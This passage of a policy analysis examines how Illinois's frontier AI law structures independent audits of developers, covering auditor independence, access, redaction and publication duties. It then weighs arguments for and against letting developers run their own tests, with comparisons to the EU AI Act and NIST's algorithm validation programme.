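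The auditor mainly examines the company rather than the model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor assesses whether the developer substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The developer must, among other things, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The audit could therefore reveal that a developer skipped a promised test, without showing whether the test was good.

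The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has to publish. To protect its secrets, the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises.

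Neither law firm describes a rule about who selects test cases, whether they must be new to the developer, or whether the auditor may run the model. Skadden reports only that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor's report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers may learn whether the auditor ran any tests. Disputes seem likely over whether model weights count as reasonably necessary.

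The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines deployment to exclude giving a third party access to a model mainly for research, development or evaluation. This could make outside testing easier, because a developer can let outsiders test a model before release without triggering the duties that come with deployment, such as publishing a transparency report.

The public and the state see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send redacted copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

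### Arguments for and against applicant-run testing

In the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's legislators concluded that providers should generally assess their own AI systems, at least in an initial phase, because professional certifiers had limited experience with such systems. Latham & Watkins expects a similar shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

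Supporters also want to save time and money. *ACVP Protocol* (Fussell, 2024), the specification behind NIST's server, is meant to help validation keep pace with normal development cycles, so that companies can deploy security fixes much sooner. An applicant who already has the model, machines and staff can usually test faster than an outsider who has to assemble them.

Confidentiality is the third concern, because a company that shares its weights cannot take them back if they leak. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law lets developers restrict auditors to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety.

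Critics reply that outsiders can't tell whether an applicant has done what it promised. The law firm Akerman described requiring only disclosure as "buyer beware". It pointed out that California and New York make developers publish safety frameworks but have no clear way yet to verify that developers follow them. NIST seems to have a similar worry, since its rules keep developers from testing their own algorithms and bar first-party laboratories from testing entropy sources.

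Cost, expertise and confidentiality seem to be good reasons to let applicants run tests, but they are weak reasons to let them choose the test cases. In NIST's algorithm programme, a company can run every test on its own machines and keep its implementation secret, while the programme's server generates the inputs and checks the outputs. An AI regulator could divide the work this way, but it would have to pay for new labelled data and find another way to establish which model produced the answers.
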